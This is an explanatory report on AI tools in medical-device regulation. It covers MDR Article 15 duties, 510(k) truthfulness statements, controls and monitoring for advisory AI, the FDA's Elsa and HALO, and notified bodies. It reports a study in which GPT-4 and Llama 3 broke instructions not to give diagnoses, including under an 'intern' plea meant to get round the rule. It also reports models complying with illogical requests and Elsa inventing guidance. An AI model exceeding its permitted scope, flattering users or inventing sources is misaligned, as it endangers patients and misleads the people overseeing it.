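The company could instruct the model to suggest passages and never to decide. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested a similar instruction on the May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3. They told each model that it was a decision support tool without FDA authorisation, that it could inform a health care professional's judgement but not replace or direct it, and that giving a specific diagnosis or treatment directive would break the rules, especially in an emergency.

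Each model then received three requests in each of five clinical settings. The first was about preventive care and the second about an emergency, such as sepsis or an opioid overdose. The third was a plea from someone claiming to be "just an intern" who did not know what to do. The researchers ran each sequence five times, which gave 25 responses per model to each kind of request.

All the final answers on preventive care followed the rules, although in four of them Llama 3 displayed forbidden advice before replacing it with a refusal. In the emergencies, all 25 of GPT-4's responses and 13 of Llama 3's broke the rules. The intern's plea was meant to get around the instruction, but it led to fewer violations than a plain request, with 20 from GPT-4 and 9 from Llama 3.

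Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, but this is hard to reconcile with their own examples of Llama 3 recommending aspirin for a severe allergic reaction and for an opioid overdose. Much of the other advice was sound, such as giving naloxone for the overdose. Sound advice leads people to stop noticing a tool's limits, because they have no reason to complain when the tool exceeds them.

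The journal version of *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) came out in March 2025. Much stronger models have replaced both systems, and the FDA has since revised the criteria, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current model would behave. A manufacturer can run the same kind of test on its own assistant by sending it requests that go beyond its intended use, some of them urgent or pleading, and repeating them after each update.

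Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes a study that points to the same weakness. Models such as GPT-4 complied with illogical medical requests even though they had the information needed to reject them.

Labels aimed at people have limits too. According to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, general-purpose models come with statements that people should not use them for clinical decisions, yet the public increasingly uses them for health decisions. Even if the assistant in the timeline had followed its instructions perfectly and ended every answer with "a specialist must confirm this", the specialist could still have copied the answer without confirming it.

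### The person responsible under EU law

The law in both the EU and the United States makes certain people answerable by name, which gives a company something firmer than a label to build on. Article 15 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation, requires each manufacturer to have at least one person responsible for regulatory compliance. This person needs four years' experience in regulatory affairs or quality management for devices, or a relevant degree and one year's experience. They are responsible for ensuring that the company:

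- checks that devices conform, as its QMS requires, before releasing them
- draws up the technical documentation and the declaration of conformity, and keeps them up to date
- monitors its devices after sale
- reports serious incidents and safety-related corrective actions
- issues the required statement for devices under clinical investigation.

Several people may share the role if the company sets out in writing who is responsible for what. The company must not put the responsible person at a disadvantage for doing the job properly. A small company can use someone from outside if that person is "permanently and continuously" at its disposal.

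The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the EU member states, gives non-binding advice on how the responsible person might carry out these duties. Its *Guidance on Article 15 of the medical device regulation (MDR)* (2023) allows checks by audit or sampling, so the person does not have to read everything an AI tool drafts. But the guidance warns that the presence of a document is not enough to conclude that it complies, which is the mistake the reviewer made in month 12.

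MDCG also expects the person's experience to be substantive and recent, and does not count time spent only on handling documents administratively or shadowing professionals. By the same reasoning, though MDCG does not say so itself, four years spent passing on a chatbot's answers might not count as experience.

Neither Article 15 nor the advice on these duties mentions AI, so it remains open whether the responsible person may use a tool to choose or check the sample, and whether they must know which documents a tool drafted. MDCG does expect the manufacturer to give the person all the information the job requires, which could reasonably include a list of its AI tools and the records that rely on them.

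The qualification rules may soon change. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing the specific qualifications with "the requisite expertise". Small companies would still need someone at their disposal, but no longer permanently and continuously. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the European Parliament would vote on the reform in December 2026. In its *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*, the UK government expects the EU to adopt it in the second quarter of 2027. The five duties would stay almost the same, but a company would have to show expertise without relying on a fixed number of years of experience.

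### The signature on a 510(k)

In the United States, section 807.87(l) requires everyone who submits a 510(k) to state that they believe, "to the best of his or her knowledge", that all the data and information are truthful and accurate and that no material fact is missing, according to eCFR's *Information required in a premarket notification submission*. Signers must give their position in the company on the form in FDA's *Premarket Notification Truthful And Accurate Statement*. A responsible person at the firm must sign, so a consultant who prepared the submission cannot sign in that person's place.

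The regulation requires the signer to state a belief, which someone who had read only the assistant's summary could sincerely hold. It does not mention AI, list checks the signer must make, or require the company to say which tools it used. The words about missing facts are the hardest to sign based on a tool's answer, because omissions are difficult to see.

The rules for premarket approval (PMA) are more explicit. According to the text on the legal site Lexaris, an omission may count as a false statement of material fact even if the person did not intend to mislead. That definition is part of the PMA rules, so it does not settle what a person who signs a 510(k) must do.

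The statement is also required only if the company files a submission. If the assistant wrongly answers that the new plastic needs no 510(k), nobody signs anything for the FDA. The company can address this by having a named person sign a similar statement about accuracy and missing facts for each decision not to file.

### Controls and the failures they stop

A read-only login prevents the assistant from adding text to a quality record or overwriting one on its own, but people can still paste its answers into the record. The record form therefore needs a field that shows whether an AI tool supplied any of the reasoning, with a link to the saved prompt and answer. With that field, the engineer in month 12 would have seen where the precedent came from.

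The assistant should also have no approval rights, so that it cannot complete a step the procedure reserves for a person. Shared logins are the usual weak point, because an AI agent working in a specialist's browser session can do whatever that specialist can do, including approve documents. The company can give the agent its own restricted account and set the quality system to require the specialist's password at each signature.

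A third control is to require every regulatory claim in the record to cite a primary source, meaning the regulation, standard or guidance itself, with its version. Earlier company decisions may help explain the reasoning but do not count as authority for what the law requires. This rule would have stopped the reuse of the month 8 record, and it also breaks the loop that began in month 15. The company can keep past decisions in the library if the assistant labels them as company decisions. The rule's weakness is that a specialist can copy a citation from the assistant without reading the source.

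Reviewers also need a way to challenge the assistant's output. Setty asks whether companies have clear escalation paths for output of uncertain quality. If reviewers must prove the assistant wrong to reject its answer but can accept it without proof, accepting is less work. A reasoned doubt should therefore be enough to pause a decision until a second specialist has resolved it by checking the source. Asking the assistant again isn't enough, because its agreement with its own earlier answer is weak evidence. Article 15 protects only the person responsible for compliance from disadvantage, but the company can extend the same protection to every reviewer.

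Finally, the company keeps a working process that does not use the tool, so that staff can still judge its answers. Andrew Gibson, a consultant who spoke alongside Robin in Al-Faruque's report, said that companies need their own competent people to assess AI output. Suppose the two specialists handle 120 design-change questions a year and answer a random tenth of them without the assistant, or six each. If the assistant saves ten minutes per question, this adds two hours of work a year. Six questions is a guess at how many a specialist needs to maintain their skill, and the company should raise the number if the unaided answers get worse. It can also switch the assistant off for a week each year to test whether work can continue during a vendor outage.

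### What to monitor

The company can watch for drift with a few simple measures, but each of them can mislead.

| Measure | Possible warning sign | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Reviewers accept almost everything | A very good tool gives the same result |
| Review time | Reviews get shorter while answers stay as long | An open window is not reading, and experienced staff are faster |
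| Sources opened | Reviewers approve answers without opening the cited text | A click does not show that anyone read or understood the source |
| Errors found later | More mistakes turn up in closed records | The number also falls when people stop looking |

The acceptance rate is the easiest measure to collect and probably the least useful. Suppose 1% of the assistant's answers are wrong and a careful reviewer catches 70% of those. The reviewer rejects 0.7% of answers, or 1.4 out of 200 on average. The chance that they reject none of the 200 is 0.993^200, or about 25%, so the company would need far more answers to distinguish a careful reviewer from someone who approves everything.

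Review times are more informative for individual cases than as an average. Nobody can check six regulations in 90 seconds, so a review that short is worth questioning even if the average looks normal. But if the company sets a minimum time, staff may leave the window open until the time has passed.

The log of opened sources doesn't record when a specialist reads a printed copy or already has the regulation open elsewhere. It also can't show whether the reviewer looked for sources the answer should have cited but didn't. Staff who know the company counts clicks may open sources without reading them.

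Errors found later come closest to measuring what the company wants to know, but a wrong decision about the plastic might surface only at an inspection or after a complaint. To get results sooner, the company can choose closed records at random and have someone decide them again from the primary sources, without seeing the original answer. It can also plant errors to estimate directly how many mistakes reviewers catch.

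The timeline suggests also measuring how many closed records lead back to a primary source. An auditor follows each regulatory claim from one document to the next until reaching either the regulation or an AI answer that nobody checked. In month 12, the trail would have ended at the month 8 record. This measure is also imperfect, because a trail that ends at the right regulation does not prove that anyone applied it correctly.

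The measures are most useful together. If reviewers accept a larger share of the tool's output while spending less time on each review and opening fewer sources, the company should repeat some of the reviews before concluding that the tool has improved. Setty warns that even when a company has clear ownership and formally approved uses, its written governance may not reflect how staff use the tools each day. The company may learn more about this by watching a specialist work through two or three questions than by reading the logs.

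### When to withdraw or reclassify the tool

The company should set its triggers before staff start using the tool, because people who depend on it will find reasons to keep it. The following events would justify stopping its use at once:

- A wrong answer has passed review and could affect patient safety or a legally required report.
- The tool has changed a quality record or approved something.
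- The company can no longer reconstruct which sources and settings produced its answers.
- No qualified reviewer is available, for example after a retirement.

Switching the tool off leaves errors in the records it has already influenced, so the company has to find every decision that relied on the tool during the affected period and decide the important ones again from the source. If each record shows whether AI supplied the reasoning, the company can find these decisions with a simple search. Without that field, it may have to reread all the design-change records since month 1.

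Reclassifying a tool means working through the original assignment questions again. A change to the tool can trigger this, such as a vendor update that adds web search or memory. So can a change in use, such as engineers asking the tool whether they need a submission when it is approved only to suggest passages. The third trigger is evidence that people have stopped checking its answers, since the assistant in the timeline qualified for the advisory path only while a specialist reviewed every answer.

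Moving a tool to the validated path makes sense when a narrow question comes up often and the company can limit the tool to controlled sources and fixed labels. Staff reliance is a poor reason to move it, because it shows only that staff trust the tool, but it may well be a reason to start testing sooner.

Months of approved answers would probably overstate the assistant's accuracy if used as test data, because the reviewers saw its answers before they decided. Questions that specialists answered unaided are better test cases, but there will be few of them. If the assistant matched all 12 unaided answers from one year, its true error rate could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. The company can add decisions from before it had the tool, once someone has checked them against the current rules.

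### Letting a reliable tool decide low-risk questions

Some companies will object that this is too much for minor questions. An accurate tool may let few mistakes through even without review. The FDA accepts lighter testing where a failure would not compromise safety, and MDCG accepts sampling.

A tool could decide some questions itself, such as whether a procedure uses the current template or whether a complaint form has an entry in every required field. Mistakes would be easy to find and correct, and the company can validate the tool for the one question it decides and check a sample of the results. The company should then treat it as a validated tool and stop calling it advisory.

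It is hard to know which questions are low-risk. A seemingly minor change, such as a new colour on a pump's label, can be dangerous if nurses use the colour to tell two drug concentrations apart. If the assistant decides which questions are minor, that sorting becomes the high-risk function, as it was with the complaint sorter, so people have to list the permitted questions in advance.

A tool may also be much less reliable in use than in tests. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) describes a randomised study in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios using one of three language models or any other source they liked. According to EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?*, the models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose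 the right course of action in 56.3% of cases and people using them in under 44.2%, and the people with models did no better than those without.

The models did better alone, and EMJ reports that participants often gave them incomplete information or misunderstood the replies. Letting the tool decide would remove the misunderstandings but not the incomplete information, because somebody still has to describe the case. The participants were members of the public and the models are now old, so the figures do not carry over to regulatory specialists. However, an engineer who forgets to mention that the drug touches the connector is making the same kind of mistake, and if the tool decides alone, no colleague is there to ask about it. The company should therefore test the tool on requests that its staff actually wrote, without filling in missing information.

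Gibson would keep people involved in clinical evaluation even if a tool could do all of it, because he thinks a one-button evaluation defeats the purpose. That argument is weaker for checking templates, where there is little to judge. When the company does hand questions to the tool, it can send every "cannot determine" and every request outside the list to a specialist. It should also bar staff from citing the tool's decisions as precedents, or someone could later use a minor answer about a label to justify a change to the pump.

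## AI use by regulators and notified bodies

If a manufacturer's own review fails, someone outside the company may still catch the mistake. FDA staff read its submissions and inspect its quality system, and in the EU a notified body assesses most devices above the lowest risk class before sale. But these reviewers now use AI as well. If a specialist at the pump manufacturer signs an AI-drafted risk analysis after a quick look, and the outside assessor reads only an AI summary of it, two qualified people will have approved the document without checking it.

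### Elsa and its early errors

The FDA launched Elsa, a chatbot for its own staff, on 2 June 2025. The agency said Elsa could, for example, summarise adverse event reports and compare product labels, and that staff were already using it to speed up reviews of clinical trial protocols and identify high-priority inspection targets. Within days, *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that some employees found Elsa accurate and helpful, while others said it could give wrong answers.

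Later that month Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's chief AI officer, told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate". He then clarified to RAPS that this applied only when staff used Elsa with a document library and the system forced it to cite documents. Without a library, it could hallucinate like any other language model. Even the narrower claim was too strong, because a real document can be out of date or fail to support the answer that cites it. Walsh also said that the agency's work passes through several layers of people before it goes out, but this helps only if one of them opens the source.

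In July, CNN spoke to six current and former FDA employees. According to Gizmodo, three described Elsa as helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, and three said it made up studies. "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one told CNN, as quoted in Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, replied that he had not heard those specific concerns. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, said that CNN had taken information out of context and relied partly on people who had never used the current version. But Walsh acknowledged the problem, according to The Decoder.

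In NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, an FDA reviewer reported no longer using Elsa to draft letters to drug companies if the letters cite FDA guidance, because it invented guidance documents. One was believable enough that colleagues searched the agency's network for it. HHS responded that language models "inherently hallucinate" and that the FDA had therefore added guardrails, disclaimers and training.

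These accounts come from a handful of people, mostly concern drugs, and describe a version of the tool that the FDA has since replaced several times. They don't include an error rate, but they show that a regulator's staff can receive the same convincing mistakes as a manufacturer's staff, and that some of the regulator's staff caught the mistakes by checking.

### Agents and direct access to the agency's data

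On 1 December 2025, the FDA gave all its employees tools for building AI agents. The uses it listed included premarket reviews, "review validation", inspections and surveillance of products on the market. The agency did not define "review validation", which could mean anything from checking that a review has all its sections to checking its conclusions. Using the tools was optional. According to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews*, a spokesperson called them "exploratory" and said that agents do not make regulatory decisions.

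The law firm Mintz (2025) noted that the FDA did not prescribe official uses for its AI agents. The agency encouraged employees to develop and validate their own. A manufacturer could not leave validation to individual employees, because ISO 13485 requires documented procedures for it. Part 820 applies to manufacturers, so it does not impose the same duty on the FDA for its own software.

Elsa 4.0 followed on 6 May 2026, together with HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 of the FDA's data sources and systems. The new version of Elsa can run custom agents, generate documents and search web data, although the agency says that it is not connected to the internet. Walsh said that Elsa now "sits on top of our data", whereas a year earlier staff had to upload documents themselves.

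Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, gives the example of a reviewer assessing a new surgical implant. The reviewer may need earlier submissions, clearances for similar devices, clinical evidence and adverse event reports, which used to sit in separate systems. With the HALO platform, one query can cover them all. This could save a lot of searching, but reviewers may no longer know which reports the model received, as they do when they upload the files themselves. If the model doesn't receive a relevant report, the reviewer may not know that the report exists, and the answer won't show that it is missing.

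The FDA says that its experts verify all inputs, analysis and use of the output. That is a demanding standard for a tool with access to so much data, and the announcement does not describe how staff meet it. Athni warns that a retrieval error could now spread through a whole review, and that staff who read fewer original documents may lose the skill to notice such errors.

At a conference that month, officials described their approach as "human in the lead" and said AI makes no regulatory decisions today. They would not rule this out for the future, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* that one official doubted inspectors could use AI during an inspection, because they would struggle to take in its output while working.

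AI can still influence a decision that a person makes. Makary told the same conference that AI was helping to identify low-risk facilities for a pilot programme of one-day inspections. If a tool wrongly classes a factory as low-risk, the inspector may make every decision on the day and still have too little time to find the problem. The pump manufacturer's complaint sorter has the same weakness.

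### The agency in late 2026

Use of AI at the FDA has grown quickly. Walsh put weekly use at about 6,000 employees in June 2025, and by December the agency said more than 70% of staff used Elsa. In April 2026, health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a House committee that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools. These figures count different groups, and none measures how much of a review depends on AI output.

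Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer, who had all helped run the programme, had left by July, according to Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026). Acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas said AI remained a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, who used to work on AI policy at the agency, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now led and governed the agency-wide work. In September, the administration named Jared Seehafer to a new post as deputy commissioner for technology and artificial intelligence, according to BioCentury's *Making center directors permanent latest signal of stability for FDA* (2026).

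The number of people available to check AI output matters as much as who is in charge of it, because a short-staffed agency has more reason to use AI and fewer experienced people who can tell when it is wrong. Athni reports that HHS dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some of them the next month. The agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

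Following an executive order, the FDA (2026) has started to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on its website. Its 16 November page on how it uses the technology has the new term in its title, but older pages still use the old one, so manufacturers looking for the current policy now have to search for both.

### What notified bodies may do

In a conformity assessment, a notified body assesses a device and the manufacturer's quality system. *Euro Convergence* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports on a May 2026 panel about AI in this work, held at a RAPS conference in Lisbon. The panel's chair, the lawyer Erik Vollebregt, said that the legislation still rests on the "qualification of people and not qualification of AI models". He concluded that a human should be "deciding", not just somewhere in the process.

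Vollebregt described these limits on a notified body's use of AI:

- Qualified staff approve all findings and decisions.
- The body does not subcontract the work.
- It documents its use of the tool so that others can trace the work and the versions involved.
- It meets expectations on validation and staff competence.
- It keeps the manufacturer's data confidential and permanently deletes it when required.

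This is a lawyer's conference summary, not an official list, but it allows considerable use of AI. Vollebregt said notified bodies already use AI to check whether files are complete and consistent, manage checklists, draft documents and handle submissions in several languages.

TÜV SÜD, a large notified body based in Germany, trained its internal system, IDAS, on data from manufacturers who volunteered. Sebastian Fischer of TÜV SÜD said the system is most useful for simple tasks, such as finding missing documents, comparing blocks of text and recognising references to standards. GMED, another notified body, built its online application platform before deciding where to add AI. Its manager for diagnostic devices, Tom Patten, said GMED is working on similar checks and on ways to review a manufacturer's data without moving it out of the manufacturer's systems.

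Even simple checks can fail without anyone noticing. If IDAS overlooks a contradiction between the risk analysis and the instructions for use, an assessor who trusts its consistency check may not compare the two documents.

Certification decisions also pass through several people, in what Vollebregt called a layered system. These layers add less protection if the people rely on the same source. If an assessor worked from an AI summary and the final decision-maker read only the assessor's report, an error in the summary would reach both. Fischer answered that people have to base decisions on the actual documentation and not on "some summary output".

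It is hard to know how closely assessors follow this. Vollebregt has noticed that questions from some auditors have become "more polished and also more prolific", and takes this as a sign that they are using AI. More questions could mean closer scrutiny, or that a model produces questions faster than anyone can judge whether they matter. Notified bodies have a backlog and pressure to cut costs, so they have a strong incentive to let the tool do more.

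The panel also discussed giving AI a larger role. Vollebregt imagined a future in which the manufacturer's AI and the notified body's AI handle administrative matters between them, approve simple issues and refer the rest to people. Fischer said that TÜV SÜD is considering letting its system communicate with a manufacturer's. This could work for a missing page number, but if the two systems also chose which issues were simple, it would be harder to say that a human was "deciding".

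In September 2024, the European Medicines Agency and the heads of the national medicines agencies published principles for their own staff on using language models. Staff should be careful about what data they enter, critically assess and cross-check the output, and know whom to consult about problems. The principles also encourage agencies to define permitted uses, train staff and monitor risks. They concern medicines regulation and do not bind notified bodies, but a notified body could adopt much the same rules.

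### When a machine writes the file and a machine audits it

Hardian Health's *Can you use Gen AI to create your regulatory documentation?* considers whether any compliance has happened if machines both create and audit all the compliance documents. Ben Howes, the consultancy's director of technology, argues that it could have if AI were at least as good as human experts at every part of the process and the manufacturer had validated its tools under subclause 4.1.6 of ISO 13485. The drafting tool would then follow the rules as well as an expert, and the auditing tool would find faults as well as an expert auditor.

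This argument has some merit, because the rules exist to make devices safe, and a sound risk analysis protects patients just as well if a machine wrote it. But if Vollebregt is right that current EU law requires qualified people to decide, the certificate might not be valid even if the tools were perfect. The device could meet every technical requirement without having gone through the required procedure.

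Howes thinks the assumptions do not hold today, because AI-written files contain invented standards, contradictions and descriptions of processes unrelated to the company's work. The article is undated, and the best models of late 2026 rarely invent laws, so the point about invented standards is probably somewhat weaker now.

The tools' lack of connection to the company's actual work is harder to fix with a better model. Suppose the pump manufacturer's drafting tool writes a procedure requiring an operator to check the expiry date on every label, and the auditing tool finds that the text complies with section 820.45. If nobody on the production line does the check, both tools have worked as intended and the company still does not comply. Howes makes the more general point that staff have to follow the processes and the records have to be true. An auditor can test this by watching the line,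 which a tool that reads only documents cannot do.

### Shared errors

Howes's argument also depends on the unstated assumption that the two tools make different mistakes. If the tools are similar, the auditing tool may miss a much larger share of the drafting tool's errors than of other errors, because whatever caused an error can also cause the auditing tool to miss it.

Suppose the pump manufacturer's tool makes 30 errors, and the notified body's tool misses 30% of the errors in files written by people. At that rate, it would miss 9 of the 30. But if 15 of the errors come from something both tools share, such as outdated training text, and the notified body's tool misses 90% of those, it would miss 15 × 0.90 + 15 × 0.30 = 18, twice as many. A notified body that had tested its tool only on files written by people would still expect it to miss 9.

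These numbers are invented, but the AI Act test by Virgolin and colleagues found such overlap between systems. The manufacturer and the authority may also use the same model. Elsa originally ran on Anthropic's Claude, according to NOTUS, and Athni reports that the FDA later switched to Google's Gemini. If a manufacturer drafts with either, a version of the same model could have checked its work.

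Choosing a different developer would help only partly, because most large models are trained on much of the same public text. The two checks become more independent if the authority's tool works from its own controlled library and a person begins with a list of requirements that neither tool produced. The authority should also test its tool on errors from AI-written files, since it will increasingly have to catch them.

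AI can improve the authority's review if it is used in addition to human review. Assessors often have time to examine only part of a long file, whereas a tool can search all of it for contradictions. In the example with shared errors, an assessor who still reads the original documents and catches half of the remaining 18 errors brings the number back down to 9. However, this saves less staff time than replacing human review would, and saving staff time is a large part of AI's appeal.

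A manufacturer cannot see how an outside assessor reached a conclusion, so it should not treat approval as proof that its own AI tool was right. If the FDA clears a 510(k) without asking about a connector's plastic, the reviewer may have examined the material and found it acceptable, or may have read a summary that left it out. The manufacturer should keep such cases out of the tool's test data until a specialist has checked the answers against the regulations.

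Hogan Lovells advises companies to use consistent terms and make sure that each conclusion in a submission can be traced to the data behind it. This probably helps the authority's AI tools, and it can also make human review easier by letting a reviewer who is short of time find the right table.

Letters from the authority need checking too. If one cites a guidance document that the pump manufacturer's specialist cannot find, the specialist should ask the reviewer for a copy before the company changes anything.
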